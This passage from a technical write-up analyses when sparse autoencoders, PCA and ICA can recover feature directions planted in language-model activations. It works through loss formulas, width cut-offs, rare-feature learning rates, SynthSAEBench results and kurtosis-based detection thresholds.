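In the first row, false firings far outnumber correct ones, and the latent reduces the loss about seven times as much by copying background fluctuations as by copying the feature. Training would then adjust the latent mainly to fit the background, and its direction could drift away from $v$ if another direction captured more of the background. In the last row, the planted feature accounts for almost all of the reduction in loss, so the background should have little effect on the latent's direction.

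Doubling the magnitude to $6s$ hardly improves precision if the threshold stays at $1.5s$. But raising the threshold to $3.5s$ requires a $\lambda$ of $7s$, which shrinks the recorded strength from $6s$ to about $2.5s$. The same $\lambda$ applies to every latent, so a tester cannot set a high threshold for one rare feature without shrinking the recorded strengths of all the others.

Some newer SAEs avoid this trade-off by separating the threshold from the strength. A JumpReLU SAE, for example, learns a threshold for each latent, outputs zero below it, and leaves larger values unchanged. It can therefore have a high threshold for a rare feature and still output the feature's full strength. The threshold still only works if the feature is strong enough to distinguish from the background. A bell curve may underestimate the strength needed, because real activations can include natural features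 that point partly along $v$ and produce large values more often than the curve predicts.

### Limited width creates a cut-off

A latent that represents one feature is not available for another. If features do not overlap, an SAE with $m$ latents minimises its loss by covering the $m$ features with the largest gains. To be covered, a planted feature must therefore have a larger gain than the smallest gain among the features the SAE would otherwise cover. The table below uses the L1 formula, with $\lambda/2 = s$, to calculate the reduction in loss per million activations for each combination of firing rate and magnitude in the GPT-2 design. Values are in units of $s^2$ and exclude the background's contribution.

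| Firing rate | $a = 1s$ | $a = 2s$ | $a = 4s$ | $a = 8s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 490 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 100 | 900 | 4,900 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 49,000 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 490,000 |

Suppose the SAE's least useful natural latent saves 5,000. The cut-off then runs diagonally across the table. A feature of magnitude $2s$ qualifies only at a firing rate of 0.01, while one of $4s$ also qualifies at 0.001. A feature of $8s$ narrowly fails at 0.0001. If planted features show this pattern, limited width is a likely cause of the misses, especially if a wider SAE recovers weaker and rarer features.

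The tester can estimate the cut-off before planting anything. For an isolated latent, $z$ equals $a - \lambda/2$ whenever the feature fires, so the gain is the average of $z^2$ over all positions. The tester can compute this average for every latent of an L1 SAE trained on the unaltered activations and see how large it is for the least useful ones. The estimate is rough because real latents overlap, so when one is removed, others can reconstruct part of what it contributed.

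When all features have similar magnitudes, the cut-off depends on firing rate alone. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a result of this kind. They order the true features from most to least common and write $T(m)$ for the sum of the firing rates of all features after the $m$-th. A sufficiently accurate sparse dictionary with $m$ directions then recovers every feature whose firing rate satisfies

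$$p_i \ge C\, T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$. A wider dictionary has a smaller $T(m)$, so it recovers a longer run of the most common features. If firing rates fall with the square of the rank, for example, the length of the guaranteed run grows with the square root of $m$, and quadrupling the width doubles it.

The theorem assumes that the strengths of all features lie in the same range and have similar distributions, so magnitude doesn't appear in the condition. The theorem also assumes that no two features always occur together, and that training finds a dictionary whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. Plascencia's results suggest that the last assumption may not always hold.

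Peng and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on fully simulated data with 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, of which exactly eight were active on each input. They varied the width of the SAE, the number of active latents and how steeply firing rates fell across features. The SAEs recovered much longer runs of common features than the theorem guarantees. They always drew feature strengths from the same uniform distribution, so the simulations don't test how magnitude affects recovery.

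The evidence from real data is less direct. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on vectors from two embedding models, which compute one vector for a whole text instead of one per token. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones, and the larger SAEs had about as many broad latents but many more narrow ones. We would expect this if wider SAEs learned the same features plus rarer ones. However, different SAEs can also learn the same direction when it is not a true feature.

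The idea of relating recovery to frequency goes back at least to 2024, when Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the rarer a concept was, the larger the dictionary needed to find a latent for it in Claude 3 Sonnet. However, a concept's frequency in text is only a rough substitute for a feature's firing rate, and the features' magnitudes were unknown. Planting features with known firing rates and magnitudes would allow a cleaner measurement of the relationship.

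The nominal width of an SAE can also overstate how many working latents it has. In the same work, the largest SAE was 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working latents, because 65% of its latents never fired, compared with 2% in the smallest. A tester should therefore compare recovery rates with the number of latents that ever fire.

### Competition for places in TopK SAEs

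A TopK SAE has no penalty and therefore no shrinkage. When an isolated planted feature fires, its latent can record the full magnitude and save $a^2$. But only $k$ latents can be active on each input, so the planted feature's latent has to displace another one. If the weakest of the $k$ latents would have had the value $\tau$, losing it costs about $\tau^2$. The gain is then roughly

$$p\,(a^2 - \tau^2)$$

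for features stronger than $\tau$, and zero for weaker ones. Since $\tau$ differs from input to input, the same planted vector can win a place on a simple token and lose it on one where many strong natural features are active. The latent's firing then depends on the rest of the activation as well as on the planted feature.

This formula gives features just above the threshold a much larger gain than the L1 formula does. With $\tau = \lambda/2 = 1$, a feature of magnitude 1.1 yields a gain of $0.21p$ in the TopK SAE but only $0.01p$ in the L1 SAE. The relative difference is smaller for stronger features: at magnitude 5, the gains are $24p$ and $16p$.

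A JumpReLU SAE trained with a fixed penalty per active latent has a gain of the same form, with that penalty in place of $\tau^2$. BatchTopK, another common variant, keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of inputs instead of the top $k$ for each input, so inputs with many strong features can use more latents.

The formula also shows that the GPT-2 design is demanding. If its SAE explains 80% of the total variance of $768s^2$, each of the 3,072 latents reduces the mean squared error by about $0.2s^2$ on average. Even if displacing another latent added no error, a planted feature with a firing rate of 0.01 and a magnitude of $4s$ would reduce it by only $0.16s^2$, and one with a rate of 0.001 and a magnitude of $8s$ by $0.064s^2$. Of the 16 combinations of rate and magnitude, only the one with the highest rate and largest magnitude, at $0.64s^2$, would reduce the error more than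 an average latent does. Recovery in the other 15 depends on how far the least useful natural latents fall below the average, which can be measured in the control SAEs.

The clearest evidence for the effect of firing rate comes from the simulated half of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, and gave each the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active ones. Matryoshka SAEs require nested subsets of their latents to reconstruct the input on their own. In one version of the data, every feature fired at a rate of 0.00625, and in the other, the rates were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 0.000003 to 0.06. All features had the same distribution of magnitudes in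 both versions.

The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features at a cosine threshold of 0.8 when firing rates were equal, but only 43% when they were unequal. The number of features, their strengths and the average number active were the same in both cases, so the loss is probably due to the rare features. The 7–9% mentioned earlier for the other three types also comes from the data with unequal rates. Nearly all the features that any of the SAEs found in that data were among the most common.

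If an SAE finds exactly the most common features in this distribution, a share of 8% corresponds to a firing-rate cut-off of about 0.03, and a share of 43% to a cut-off of about 0.0009. The most common 8% of features account for only about 55% of all firings, but the SAEs that found 8% explained 71% of the variance, so they evidently reconstructed a good deal of it with the wrong directions.

Unequal firing rates cannot explain every failure to recover features, however. When all 3,200 features were equally common, BatchTopK recovered only three, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka did almost as badly, even though every feature had the same expected gain and there was a latent available for each. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves training less freedom to settle on an alternative solution.

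An injection test should include some strong and common planted features to check the SAE itself. If the SAE misses those too, its failure on rare features is weak evidence that rarity is the cause.

### Rare features also learn slowly

A feature can be worth a latent and still go unrecovered because training ends too soon. Consider a latent that already fires exactly when the planted feature does, with the right strength, but whose decoder direction $d$ is still wrong. The average squared error is $p\,a^2\|v - d\|^2$, and its gradient with respect to $d$ is

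$$2\,p\,a^2\,(d - v).$$

For the same error, a feature that is ten times rarer produces an average update one tenth as large. The product $p\,a^2$, where $p$ is the firing rate and $a$ is the magnitude, determines how fast plain gradient descent learns a feature's direction. It also largely determines whether the feature is worth assigning a latent.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, prove a more general version for a model in which each latent is either on or off. With the firings held fixed, the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least $p_{\max}/p_{\min}$ times as long to learn as the fastest, where $p_{\max}$ and $p_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest firing rates. Most SAE training uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales each update by the typical size of recent gradients. This reduces the lower bound to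 $\sqrt{p_{\max}/p_{\min}}$. In the GPT-2 design, the firing rates differ by a factor of 1,000, so under Adam the rarest planted features would need at least about 32 times as long as the most common ones.

Both results assume that the SAE already detects when each feature fires. In practice, a new latent has to learn this at the same time, and a latent that never fires gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. Large SAEs can have many such latents while rare features still have no latent. Common remedies are an extra loss term for inactive latents and resampling, which moves an inactive latent to a direction that the SAE reconstructs poorly.

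### Rare features in SynthSAEBench

SynthSAEBench, a large simulated benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, tests a much wider range of firing rates than of magnitudes. It has 16,384 features, of which about 34 are active on each input. Their base firing rates fall from 0.4 to 0.0005, a factor of 800. Their average magnitudes fall only from 5.0 to 4.0, so the squares of those magnitudes differ by a factor of less than 1.6.

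Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than features. At that width, an SAE with one latent per recovered feature can recover at most 25% of the features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) does not reflect this limit because it averages only over matched pairs, so it can reach 1 even when three quarters of the features have no latent. In their experiments, Matryoshka SAEs had the highest MCC despite relatively poor reconstruction.

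Vafaii and colleagues used the same benchmark with one latent per feature, so that width did not limit how many features an SAE could recover. Increasing the width from 4,096 to 16,384 latents lowered the MCC of BatchTopK from 0.73 to 0.54 but raised that of the L1 SAE from 0.60 to 0.65. One likely reason is that about 10% of the latents in the wide BatchTopK SAE never fired, compared with less than 1% in the L1 SAE. In the wide JumpReLU SAE, about half never fired.

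Vafaii and colleagues propose BeFOND to handle rare features. It has no encoder. For each input, it starts with a probability that each latent is on and refines these probabilities in repeated steps, as latents with overlapping directions suppress each other. It then updates the decoder with a natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's predictions rather than its parameters. For this model, that means multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of a matrix that records how often latents fire, alone and together, so a rare latent's small gradient is divided by a correspondingly small number. Under idealised conditions, including fixed firings and a correct estimate of that matrix, every direction then learns at the same rate.

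The table shows the results with 16,384 latents on fully simulated data. The F1 column gives the average over the least common quarter of features. Silent latents are those that never fired on a million test inputs. Matching Pursuit chooses latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. The rows marked "improved" use retuned settings and either resampling or another way to keep latents active. Each of these rows comes from a single run, while the other rows are averages over three runs.

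| Method | MCC | F1 on rarest quarter | Silent latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.19 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| L1 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 149 |
| BatchTopK, improved | 0.81 | 0.59 | 504 |
| JumpReLU, improved | 0.86 | 0.73 | 367 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.81 | 0.82 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, improved | 0.84 | 0.85 | 495 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.95 | fewer than 1 |

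BeFOND has the best results, but the improved versions of the ordinary SAEs close much of the gap. Matryoshka's F1 on rare features rises from 0.41 to 0.85 without any natural gradient. When an SAE misses rare planted features, testers should therefore count its silent latents before attributing the failure to the features' low firing rate. Matching Pursuit also does well here, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that with only 4,096 latents it improved reconstruction without learning the true features. The best method for finding rare features evidently depends on the number of latents.

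To test the effect of the natural gradient, Vafaii and colleagues compared versions of their method with and without it. The version that used natural gradients for both the probabilities and the decoder reached an F1 of 0.28 on rare features after 1,000 updates, better than either version with an ordinary decoder gradient after 100,000. They tuned each version separately, so the comparison doesn't hold everything else constant, but tuning alone probably doesn't explain a hundredfold difference in the number of updates. In their current implementation, BeFOND takes about 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

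When trained on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND outperformed the other methods at detecting some concepts with a single latent and at changing one attribute of an input without affecting others. Those tests don't measure recovery of rare features.

The rare features in these experiments on simulated data had plenty of examples. A feature with a firing rate of 0.0005 is active about 100,000 times in 200 million training inputs, compared with 50 times for the rarest planted features in the GPT-2 design. A natural gradient can compensate for small updates, but it also amplifies the noise in them and can't supply missing examples. With only 50 examples at a magnitude of $2s$, even someone who knows the firing positions can't reach a cosine similarity of 0.8, so a better optimiser is unlikely to.

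## When PCA and ICA can find a planted direction

An SAE can miss a planted feature because of its penalty, its width or its training schedule. PCA has none of these settings and ICA has few, so it is easier to calculate which planted features they can find. PCA finds directions with unusually high variance, while ICA finds directions along which the distribution of activations is far from Gaussian.

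The thresholds below were derived for normally distributed backgrounds, and the experiments on real activations did not include a planted direction. Magnitudes are in units of the background's standard deviation.

### The variance threshold for PCA

A planted feature adds $a$ along $v$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. If its timing is independent of the background, it raises the variance along $v$ by

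$$\beta = a^2\,p\,(1-p).$$

For $a = 5$ and $p = 0.001$ this is 0.025. Suppose the background is isotropic, with a variance of 1 in every direction. With unlimited data, PCA would find $v$ however small $\beta$ was, because the variance would still be largest along $v$.

With $n$ activations in $d$ dimensions, some directions have a higher measured variance by chance. The eigenvalues of the measured covariance matrix spread out between $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2$ and $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$, a result known as the Marčenko–Pastur law. For a million activations in 768 dimensions, they run from 0.945 to 1.056. PCA can detect the planted direction only if

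$$\beta > \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

This is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold, named after three mathematicians. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, derive it by asking where the planted direction's eigenvalue $\lambda$ would lie. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ are the measured eigenvalues of the background alone, $\lambda$ has to satisfy

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda - \lambda_i} = \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

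For $\lambda$ above the background's range, the left side is largest at the upper edge, where it equals $\sqrt{n/d}$. If $\beta$ is below the threshold, $1/\beta$ is larger than $\sqrt{n/d}$, so no eigenvalue can separate from the background.

In the example the threshold is 0.0277. A feature with $a = 5$ falls just short, and one with $a = 6$ passes with a $\beta$ of 0.036. Its measured eigenvalue is about 1.058, only slightly above the background's upper edge. Feldman, Misiakiewicz and Romanov (2024), in *Sparse PCA*, give the squared cosine between the top component and $v$ above the threshold:

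$$\cos^2 = \frac{1 - \dfrac{d}{n\beta^2}}{1 + \dfrac{d}{n\beta}}.$$

For $a = 6$ the cosine is 0.63, so the feature is detectable but fails a matching threshold of 0.8. It passes once $a$ reaches about 6.9. These formulas hold in the limit of large $d$ and $n$, so the transition in 768 dimensions would be less sharp.

The smallest detectable magnitude is roughly $(d/n)^{1/4}/\sqrt{p}$. A feature that fires a hundred times less often needs ten times the magnitude to be detected, and halving that threshold takes sixteen times as much data.

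Feldman and colleagues also study methods that can work below the threshold when $v$ is sparse, meaning that few of its entries are nonzero. This sparsity is unrelated to how rarely the feature fires. A uniformly random $v$ has 768 nonzero entries, so these methods are unlikely to help unless the tester plants features on only a few neurons.

PCA can also fail to separate features when the tester plants several at once. Two perpendicular features with the same firing rate and magnitude raise the variance equally in every direction of the plane they span. PCA may then return any perpendicular pair of directions in that plane, and in the worst case each has a cosine of only 0.71 with both planted directions.

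### Uneven backgrounds

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. The directions with the most variance are therefore mostly ones in which the background already varies a lot, and a small addition along $v$ barely changes them.

To see how much this matters, take a background whose eigenvalues are evenly spread between 0.5 and 1.5, and assume unlimited data. If $v$ is random, the eigenvalue equation for a matrix with one added direction gives the top component's cosine with $v$ as

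$$\frac{u}{\sinh u}, \qquad u = \frac{1}{2\beta}.$$

The feature that passed the isotropic threshold, with $\beta = 0.036$, now leaves the top component no closer to $v$ than a random direction would be. Reaching a cosine of 0.8 requires a $\beta$ of 0.42. At a firing rate of 0.001, that means a magnitude of about 21, or about three quarters of the length of a typical activation. Collecting more activations does not help, because sampling noise is no longer the obstacle. Many real layers are much more uneven than this example.

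Bandeira and colleagues mention that noise that differs between directions can be rescaled until it is the same in all of them. A tester could estimate the background's covariance from separate, unaltered activations and use it to rescale the altered ones. The isotropic threshold would then apply approximately. But someone looking for a network's own features has no copy of the activations with those features removed. If they estimate the covariance from the data they want to analyse, the rescaling also removes the extra variance that PCA needs to find the feature.

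### Kurtosis after whitening

ICA starts with exactly this rescaling, called whitening. If the activations have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, it computes

$$y = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu),$$

which gives every direction a variance of 1. Any rotation of $y$ keeps these variances equal, so ICA chooses between rotations by how far their coordinates are from a normal distribution.

A simple measure of non-normality is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of a centred variable divided by its squared variance, minus 3. It is zero for a normal distribution and large for a variable that is usually near zero but occasionally far from it. To find the value that a planted feature produces, suppose the background is normal and isotropic. Fourth cumulants, the unnormalised form of excess kurtosis, add up for independent variables, and the normal part contributes zero. The planted part contributes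 $a^4$ times the fourth cumulant of a biased coin toss, so the excess kurtosis along $v$ is

$$\kappa = \frac{a^4\,p(1-p)\,\big[1 - 6p(1-p)\big]}{\big[1 + a^2p(1-p)\big]^2}.$$

For $a = 5$ and $p = 0.001$, the numerator is 0.621, the denominator is 1.051, and $\kappa$ is 0.59. The same feature raises the variance by only 2.5%. If $v$ were already known, then with a million activations the variance would change by about 18 standard errors and the kurtosis by about 120.

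For rare features, kurtosis grows roughly as $a^4 p$ and variance as $a^2 p$, so if two features add the same variance, the one that fires a tenth as often has about ten times the kurtosis. Learning a strong feature reduces an SAE's loss by an amount that grows roughly as $a^2 p$, so ICA favours rare, strong features more than an SAE does. Kurtosis is not always a reliable signal, because it falls to zero at a firing rate of about 21% and is negative between there and 79%.

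Whitening also changes the effective magnitude. In whitened coordinates, the planted vector has length

$$a\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v},$$

which is large if $v$ lies in directions where the background varies little. Consider again a background in which 77 of 768 directions share half of the variance. A random $v$ with $a = 5$ has an effective magnitude of 6.4, which raises the kurtosis from 0.59 to about 1.5. If $v$ lies entirely within the 77 high-variance directions, the kurtosis drops to about 0.025.

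For the same reason, the tester has to compare $v$ with the directions that the ICA components add to the activation, rather than with the vectors used to compute the components' values from it. Under ideal recovery, the direction that the planted component adds should match $v$, but the vector used to compute its value is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}v$, which can point well away from $v$.

### How much data the search needs

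Even when the kurtosis along $v$ is obvious to someone who knows $v$, it can be hard to find in 768 dimensions. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) analysed this search for FastICA, the most widely used ICA algorithm. Their simulated data are normal in every direction except one, which contains a signal that is +1 or −1 equally often, plus normal noise. They then whiten the data.

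FastICA starts from a random direction $w$ and repeatedly replaces it with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,G'(w\cdot y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[G''(w\cdot y)\big]\,w,$$

rescaled to length 1. The averages run over the data. $G$ is a function that measures non-normality, typically the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine, and the primes denote derivatives.

Ricci and colleagues prove that FastICA needs on the order of $d^4$ samples to find the direction in one step. A rough calculation shows why. The starting cosine between $w$ and $v$ is about $1/\sqrt d$. After whitening, the useful part of the update is proportional to the cube of that cosine, or $d^{-3/2}$. Random errors in the averages add up over $d$ directions to a length of about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The useful part is larger than this error only when $n$ exceeds $d^4$.

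In simulations, FastICA made no progress with $d^2$ samples per step, progressed slowly and erratically with slightly more than $d^3$, and found the direction within a few steps with $d^4$. Stochastic gradient descent, which processes one sample at a time, needs about $d^3$ samples. The best efficient methods need only about $d^2$. With unlimited computing time, a number of samples proportional to $d$ would be enough.

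For GPT-2 small, the best efficient methods require about $d^2$, or 590,000, activations. FastICA requires about $d^4$, or 350 billion, which would take more than 1,000 terabytes to store. The largest published ICA study of the model used a million activations, roughly $d^{2.1}$. That is slightly more than the best efficient methods require, but 350,000 times fewer than FastICA requires. The scaling laws omit constants, so this comparison is only approximate.

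A single activation can produce a false match, which helps explain why $d^2$ is a natural limit for methods based on kurtosis. A whitened activation typically has length $\sqrt d$, so it contributes $d^2/n$ to the average fourth power along its own direction. With a million activations in 768 dimensions, this is 0.59, the same as the kurtosis of the planted feature with $a = 5$. In 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma-2-2B, it would be about 5. Särelä and Vigário (2003), in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, described this error in artificial signals and brain recordings, where ICA produces spurious components consisting of a single spike when there are too few samples or too much noise. The logarithmic choice of $G$ reduces the problem because it gives extreme values less weight than kurtosis does.

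Mao and Wein (2021), in *Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace*, analyse an efficient method that avoids FastICA's slow search. In whitened coordinates, it computes the matrix

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(\|y_t\|^2 - d\big)\, y_t y_t^\top,$$

apart from a constant correction, and takes the leading eigenvector. Activations in which the feature fires are slightly longer than average, so they get more weight. On average, $M$ has the value 2 along every normal direction and $2 + \kappa$ along $v$.

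Mao and Wein prove that the method works when $d$ times the firing rate is far below $\sqrt n$. Here the first quantity is 0.77 and the second is 1,000, so the condition would easily be met. But their basic model has no background along $v$, so the component along $v$ is exactly zero whenever the feature is off. They note that adding normal noise gives another instance of the same problem, but the noise makes the signal much less distinctive.

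The random part of $M$ behaves roughly like a symmetric matrix of independent entries with variance $2d/n$. By the threshold that Bandeira and colleagues give for such matrices, $\kappa$ has to exceed about $\sqrt2\,d/\sqrt n$ once noise is included, or 1.09 in this example. The table compares the magnitudes at which the two methods begin to detect a feature in an isotropic background, with a million activations in 768 dimensions.

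| Firing rate | PCA | Fourth-moment method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 53 | 18 |
| 0.0001 | 17 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

The fourth-moment method does better than PCA for features that fire less often than about once in 1,400 activations, and PCA does better for more common ones. However, PCA's advantage depends on the background being isotropic. The fourth-moment method can handle an uneven background because it includes whitening.

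An on-off feature also skews the distribution along $v$, because it pushes activations in only one direction. The standard choices of $G$ are symmetric, so they do not measure this skewness. Ricci and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that FastICA cannot find a signal that differs from a Gaussian only in its skewness. A method that also used skewness might therefore find planted features with less data.

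### Making ICA work on language models

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) argue that researchers have underestimated ICA because standard software fails on language model activations. They fitted FastICA to a million residual-stream activations per layer from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. The unmodified procedure produced an acceptable fit for only 2 of GPT-2 small's 12 layers.

Their most effective change was to divide each activation by its length before whitening. Statisticians call the result a spatial sign, and *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (Feng, 2026) covers its use in methods that must stay stable when data contain extreme values. In GPT-2, this normalisation raised the number of acceptable layers from 2 to 8. A few very large activations can dominate the fourth moment of any direction that points towards them, so equalising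 the lengths probably removes many spurious solutions. The drawback for an injection test is that normalisation makes a fixed planted magnitude vary between activations.

Liu and Han also relaxed the rule for accepting a fit. Ordinary FastICA requires every component to settle, so a single oscillating component can get the whole layer rejected. Their fallback rule accepts the layer if 95% of the components have settled and marks the others as unstable. Together with normalisation, this gave 10 acceptable layers. For the remaining difficult layers, they halved the number of components until the fit passed.

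A component that has stopped changing may not be a feature of the network, so Liu and Han had experts label 50 randomly chosen components from each of three models. The experts found a usable description for 142 of the 150 and were highly confident in 127. One GPT-2 component, for example, responded to the word "after", and another to discussions of video games. A second expert tested the 127 confident labels with prompts that should or should not activate the component. The results supported 121 of the labels and partly supported the other 6. Like reading SAE latents by hand, this method cannot show which features ICA missed.

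ICA and SAEs often find different directions. Liu and Han compared each ICA component with the closest decoder direction in a public SAE for the same layer. Among the 50 sampled GPT-2 components, the median absolute cosine was 0.44 and the highest was 0.75. The figures for the other two models were similar. At a threshold of 0.8, none of the 150 components would count as a match, although the median is far above what random directions would produce.

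Some of the closest pairs did respond to the same text. For one GPT-2 component with a cosine of 0.44, the nearest SAE latent was the most active latent on the component's strongest example. For the component with the lowest cosine, 0.10, the nearest latent did not activate. When the two methods disagree, such comparisons cannot show which has the better direction unless the correct direction is already known.

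### Why a million activations can be enough

ICA's success on GPT-2 resembles a discrepancy that Ricci and colleagues found between their theory and their results on real images. On patches of photographs, FastICA made no progress with $2d$ samples but found a non-normal direction from the start with $2d^2$. They ruled out skewness as the cause. They also tried a simulated signal with heavier tails, and FastICA still needed about $d^4$ samples, although the larger random fluctuations may sometimes help. Their main explanation is that natural images are very far from normal along some directions.

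The same is true of language models. In Liu and Han's sample of GPT-2 components, the median excess kurtosis was about 24, and the highest was 298. In the rough calculation behind the $d^4$ requirement, the useful part of the update is also proportional to $\kappa$, so the requirement becomes $d^4/\kappa^2$. Finding a component with an excess kurtosis of 24 then takes about 1/1,700 as much data as finding the planted feature, whose excess kurtosis is 0.59.

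Liu and Han's version of FastICA also starts up to 768 components at once, in perpendicular directions. For any given target, one of these starts will probably have a cosine of about 0.12 with it, instead of the typical 0.036. The amount of data required falls with the sixth power of the starting cosine, so the better start reduces the requirement by another factor of about 1,400. Together, the two effects lower the estimate for a typical natural component to roughly 400,000 activations, which is consistent with ICA working on a million. This agreement is only suggestive, because the calculation leaves out constant factors.

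The planted feature with $a = 5$ benefits only from the larger number of starts. By the same estimate, finding it would still take about 700 million activations, and the nearest start might converge to a natural component first. At a firing rate of 0.001, a planted feature would need a magnitude of about 12 to be found with a million activations. An injection test could check this prediction and show whether ICA's success with strongly non-normal components extends to weaker ones.

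If ICA misses a feature, the tester can run it again with one component starting at $v$. If the component stays there, the original search probably failed to reach a good solution. If it moves away, $v$ is not a stable solution for that data and choice of $G$. This second run uses the known answer, so it should not count towards the recovery rate. For a fair attempt with less data, which doesn't use $v$, the tester could start FastICA from a direction estimated by an efficient fourth-moment method.

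### No more components than dimensions

ICA can find at most one component per dimension, even with unlimited data, because its solution after whitening is a rotation, and a rotation in 768 dimensions consists of 768 perpendicular directions. If ICA already returns 768 components for the unaltered activations, it has no spare component for a planted feature.

Suppose a two-dimensional whitened background has two natural features along perpendicular axes, and the tester plants a third halfway between them. If ICA's components line up with the natural features, the planted one has a cosine of 0.71 with each component. If the planted feature is much less Gaussian than the others, ICA may rotate one component onto it. The other component must then be perpendicular to the planted feature, so each natural feature has a cosine of at most 0.71 with either component. At a threshold of 0.8, ICA can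 find either the planted feature or the two natural ones, but not all three.

In 768 dimensions, a random planted feature overlaps only slightly with each natural component. ICA can therefore give the feature its own component by dropping one natural component, likely one of those closest to normally distributed, and tilting the others a little. In Liu and Han's GPT-2 sample, 49 of 50 components had an excess kurtosis of at least 3, so a planted feature with an excess kurtosis of 0.59 would be unlikely to get its own component. If it doesn't, it adds a small amount to many components each time it fires.

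The number of features planted per run also matters more for ICA than for an SAE. The 80 features in the GPT-2 design would take up 2.6% of the SAE's 3,072 latents but more than 10% of ICA's 768 components. A tester comparing the two methods should plant fewer features at a time or expect ICA to lose more of the background's own components.

Using fewer components makes the limit stricter. FastICA normally reduces the number by keeping only the principal components with the most variance. If it keeps 384 of 768 dimensions, a random $v$ retains on average half of its squared length, so no component can have a cosine much above 0.71 with it. Every feature planted along such a direction would fail a threshold of 0.8 unless it was strong enough to change which dimensions PCA kept. The tester should report the number of components for each layer and the share of $v$ in the retained dimensions.

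Overcomplete ICA allows more sources than dimensions. *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that does not require sparse sources, and Liu and Han suggest such methods as a next step for language models. *Identifiability of overcomplete ICA* studies when the distribution of the data uniquely determines the source directions, apart from their order and scale. Even when it does, the directions alone do not determine how active each source was on a given input, because there are more unknowns than measurements. An overcomplete method could therefore recover a planted direction exactly and still leave its firing positions uncertain.

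## Interference from other features

The background that the calculations so far mostly treated as noise consists largely of other features. A decomposition can confuse a planted feature with one of them. Two features can overlap in direction, as measured by their cosine similarity, which mainly makes it harder to tell which of them fired. They can also overlap in time, meaning that they tend to fire together, which mainly makes it harder to tell their directions apart.

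No published experiment appears to have measured either effect with directions planted in real activations. The evidence comes from calculations, fully simulated data and a few studies of natural features in real language models.

### Varying one kind of overlap at a time

To vary directional overlap, the tester can plant $v$ at a chosen angle to a known direction $u$, using the formula given earlier, and keep the magnitude and firing positions fixed. But if activations vary unusually much along $u$, changing the angle also changes the background along $v$. Suppose the standard deviation is $3s$ along $u$ and $s$ in directions perpendicular to it. At a cosine similarity of 0.6, the standard deviation along $v$ is about $2s$, so a planted magnitude of $4s$ is only two standard deviations. The tester can avoid this by choosing a $u$ with ordinary variance or by planting both features.

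Temporal overlap needs a different adjustment. Let $r$ be the share of positions where the neighbouring feature fires. If the planted feature fires with probability $q_1$ at those positions and $q_0$ elsewhere, its firing rate is

$$p = r\,q_1 + (1-r)\,q_0.$$

Any pair of values that satisfies this equation leaves $p$ unchanged. With $p = 0.001$ and $r = 0.01$, setting both probabilities to 0.001 makes the two features independent. Raising $q_1$ to 0.05 and lowering $q_0$ to about 0.0005 makes half of the planted firings coincide with the neighbour's. Setting $q_1$ to 0.1 and $q_0$ to 0 makes all of them coincide. If the neighbour is a natural feature, the tester has to estimate when it fires from an existing SAE latent, which may not match it. Planting both features also avoids this problem.

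For larger groups of planted features, the tester can borrow a method from the simulator of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. At each position, the simulator draws one normally distributed number per feature, with chosen correlations between the numbers. Feature $i$ fires if its number exceeds $\Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The correlations determine which features fire together without changing how often each one fires, which depends only on its threshold. To build a hierarchy, the simulator switches a child feature off wherever its parent is off, and raises the child's initial probability so that nesting doesn't make it rarer.

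Some directional overlap is unavoidable when there are more directions than dimensions. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, measure it by the average squared cosine between pairs of directions. The Welch bound gives the minimum possible value of this average. For 3,072 directions in 768 dimensions, it implies a root-mean-square cosine of at least about 0.031. Random directions have 0.036, which is close to the minimum. But an average over all pairs is of little use for judging interference with a planted feature that has one close neighbour.

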